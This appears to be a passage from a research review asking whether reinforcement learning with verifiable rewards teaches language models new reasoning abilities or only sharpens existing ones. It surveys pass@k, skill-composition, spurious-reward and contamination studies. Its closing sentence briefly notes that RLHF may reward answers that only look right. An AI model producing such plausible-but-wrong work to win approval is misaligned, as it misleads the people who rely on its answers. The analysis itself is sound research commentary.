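To check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On the competition problems, after removing those that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions to 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RLVR model. These samples are small, but luck doesn't explain the main result, because the curves also crossed in programming, where a random program has almost no chance of passing a full set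 of tests.

A more practical objection is that a correct answer among 256 is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A programmer with good tests can run all 256 programs, using 256 times the compute, but a student with a maths problem has no such test to pick out the right answer.

Reliability also matters more when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time. For a 200-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from less than one in a billion to 13%. The base model could already do every step, but no realistic number of attempts would get it through all 200. Whether RLVR has added an ability here depends on whether one measures ability by individual steps or by finished tasks.

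Yue and colleagues may also have stopped too soon, since they trained for at most 450 steps. Nvidia's ProRL ran for thousands, and its developers argue that this let the model solve some problems that it couldn't solve before, even with extensive sampling. But ProRL didn't start from a base model, so it doesn't show what RLVR adds to pretraining alone. More steps also lowered pass@256 in Yue and colleagues' experiment, so longer training can't be enough by itself, and what the model is trained on must matter too.

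### Learning to combine skills

RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of made-up functions that transform a string of text, for example by reversing a word or doubling its last letter. They then used RLVR to train the model on problems that required applying one function to the result of another.

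The model learned to solve combinations that it hadn't practised, including some with more than two functions. It could also combine skills in a different task, as long as it already knew that task's basic skills. Further next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. RLVR on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them.

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier pass@k results were misleading because researchers used tasks that the base model already did well. In Yue and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH500 problems within 256 attempts before any RLVR, which left only 19 problems on which RLVR could have shown a new ability. The argument doesn't apply to Yue and colleagues' olympiad problems, because the base model never solved about 30% of them.

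*Composition-RL* (2026) tried the same idea on more realistic problems, each made by joining two existing ones. Models trained with RLVR on these pairs did better on chains of three than models trained with RLVR on the original problems. Average accuracy was 69.4% compared with 40.3% at 4 billion parameters, and 78.4% compared with 58.5% at 30 billion. Because these are averages, they don't rule out that the base models could sometimes solve such chains too.

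### Watching a new method appear

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which a program could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and got a reward only if it ended on the right letter in the right format. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts.

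Before RLVR, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RLVR, it reliably solved problems in these groups within 16 attempts.

At first, the model just got better at applying the single rules. After about 5,000 training iterations, it began to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a". The pretraining data contained no merged steps. By about 12,500 iterations, merged steps had become more common than single ones, and most were shortcuts the model had already used earlier in training.

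The model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in a total of 32,768 attempts, so its average chance of success was probably below 0.01%. These failures don't prove that the ability was new. The training record is better evidence, because it shows the model building its shortcuts gradually and then reusing them on other problems.

However, the harder problems were hard only because of the limit on length. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved many of them using the rules it had already learned. RLVR taught it a more efficient method, which is a gain in ability, but a smaller one than learning to solve problems it could not have solved with any number of tokens.

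Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RLVR with fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers. Fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. It also taught the model many invalid shortcuts, because an answer can contain a bad step and still end on the right letter. RLVR compares successes with failures, so if a bad step appears in 1 of 4 successful answers but in 9 of 12 failed ones, RLVR makes that step less likely, while fine-tuning on the successes teaches the model to copy it.

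They then ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, by having it simplify logic circuits. After RLVR, the model again produced valid shortcuts within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

### An experiment in which nothing new appeared

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used arithmetic in a number system with 11 elements, written in made-up symbols so that the model couldn't rely on maths it already knew. In some problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number, which suits working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which suits working backwards.

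They fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, using problems with two to five steps. All three copies got about 80% of such problems right. RLVR on problems with six to nine steps then gave very different results:

| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy on longer problems after RLVR |
|---|---|
| Forward only | about 60% |
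| Backward only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

The copy that had seen both methods learned which one to use for each problem. The others got better at the method they knew but never discovered the second. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects and improves existing strategies without creating new ones.

Their training may have been too short for that. It ran for 500 to 1,000 steps, with a KL penalty, while the merged rules in the string task began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations. The two kinds of discovery also differ, because a model can merge two rules by skipping a line it would otherwise have written, but it can't reach backward reasoning by shortening forward reasoning. RLVR seems able to build new methods from pieces the model uses often, but there is much less evidence that it can find methods that can't be built this way.

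### Problems that are hard but not too hard

The difficulty of the practice problems may explain why studies of RLVR disagree. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on made-up word problems (about the number of animals in a zoo, for example) that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with RLVR on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

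On problems with up to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on standard tests. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Training on problems that were already familiar or far too hard did not produce this gain.

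A model learns no more from a group of answers that all fail than from a group that all succeed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training on problems that the model fails on its first attempt but solves within k attempts. As the model improves, it can solve harder problems within k attempts, and the developer can add those.

RLVR's success still depended on the pretraining data. In another experiment, the models had to solve long problems in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RLVR failed when problems from that setting made up none of the pretraining data or only 0.1% of it. When they made up 1%, RLVR could teach the model to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations, even though the pretraining examples were all very simple. Pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

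Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model keeps predicting tokens, but on narrower data close to the later tasks. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RLVR did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than RLVR alone. Many published "base models" may already have had mid-training, which is another reason to be careful about using them as a baseline.

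### Why random rewards can raise scores

A higher score after RLVR doesn't always mean the model learned from having its answers checked. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about whether an answer was right. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the MATH-500 questions correctly.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
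|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards did little to improve most other model families. Llama and OLMo models generally stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to pretraining.

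They found that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code, and this habit might matter. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, over 90% included code, even when the rewards were random.

This habit can explain only part of the gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is about 8 of the 21 points gained. Some of the rest may come from formatting, since rewarding any boxed answer added 13.8 points. The model is also so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant one could raise its score before training.

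Random rewards should weaken each habit as often as they strengthen it, so it is still odd that they teach a model anything. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clipping that GRPO shares with PPO. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall by 20% but can't rise by 20%, because no probability exceeds 100%. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of common tokens but no increases, so on balance the model does more of what it already did most.

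Not everyone accepts this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, describes two others. One is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. The other explanation is that strong models in general benefit from random rewards, since some models outside the Qwen family have gained too and the effect of clipping looks too small to explain the gains. According to the review, the question is still open.

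Shao and colleagues' results on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to be in their models' training data, somewhat support the idea that Qwen's training data included the older tests. On the 2025 test, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

A large gain by a Qwen model on an old test is therefore poor evidence that RLVR has taught it to reason. Memorisation may also have skewed the results of Yue and colleagues, who mostly tested Qwen models. If a base model has memorised some solutions, its pass@256 overstates how well it can reason, and RLVR looks less useful by comparison. Memorisation probably doesn't explain their whole result, because the curves also crossed for Llama and on programming problems published since August 2024.

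Random rewards may still be useful as a test of what a model can already do. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using them to measure how much a model can improve without feedback on correctness. In one experiment with OLMo-2, the researchers replaced the maths questions with random tokens. The training results depended sharply on whether the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, so the instruction must have been bringing out useful behaviour.

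### Do these findings hold for frontier models?

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the clearest evidence for new abilities comes from much smaller models on artificial tasks. Shao and colleagues claim that RLVR brings out existing abilities, but they limit this claim to the amounts of compute used in openly published training recipes. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

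Frontier developers have probably gone well beyond those amounts. Harmon and colleagues write that developers now run post-training in several stages, often with as much data as early pretraining used. These totals include supervised data, so they don't show how much of the compute goes to RLVR.

More compute helps only if the model has suitable problems to practise on. A developer who uses a hundred times as much compute on problems the model can already solve may get a more reliable model with no new abilities. But if the developer keeps adding harder problems as the model improves, each round builds on skills learned in the last one. After many rounds, the model could solve problems that its base model would almost never solve. The experiments on combining skills make this plausible, though they covered only a few levels of difficulty.

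RLVR has more opportunity to add abilities on long tasks. In most of the experiments above, the model wrote one answer and got one reward. An agent that writes software can run its program, read the error and try again, so it learns from information that wasn't in its pretraining data. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might produce abilities that the single-answer training in their experiments did not. Small gains in reliability also compound over hundreds of steps, as in the earlier calculation, so the crossing curves on short maths problems are a poor guide to an agent's performance on a task that takes days.

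Outsiders can't easily test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to frontier models, because pass@k comparisons require the base model, and companies rarely release it. The developers could run the comparison on new, long tasks with thorough checks of the answers.

A clear result for RLVR wouldn't settle the question for RLHF. In the experiments where models gained new skills, a program checked whether difficult attempts had succeeded, and the models practised on problems slightly too hard for them. RLHF usually lacks both the automatic check and the problems chosen for their difficulty. If labellers can't tell whether a hard proof is valid, their preferences can't reward the rare attempt that works, and may reward one that only looks right.
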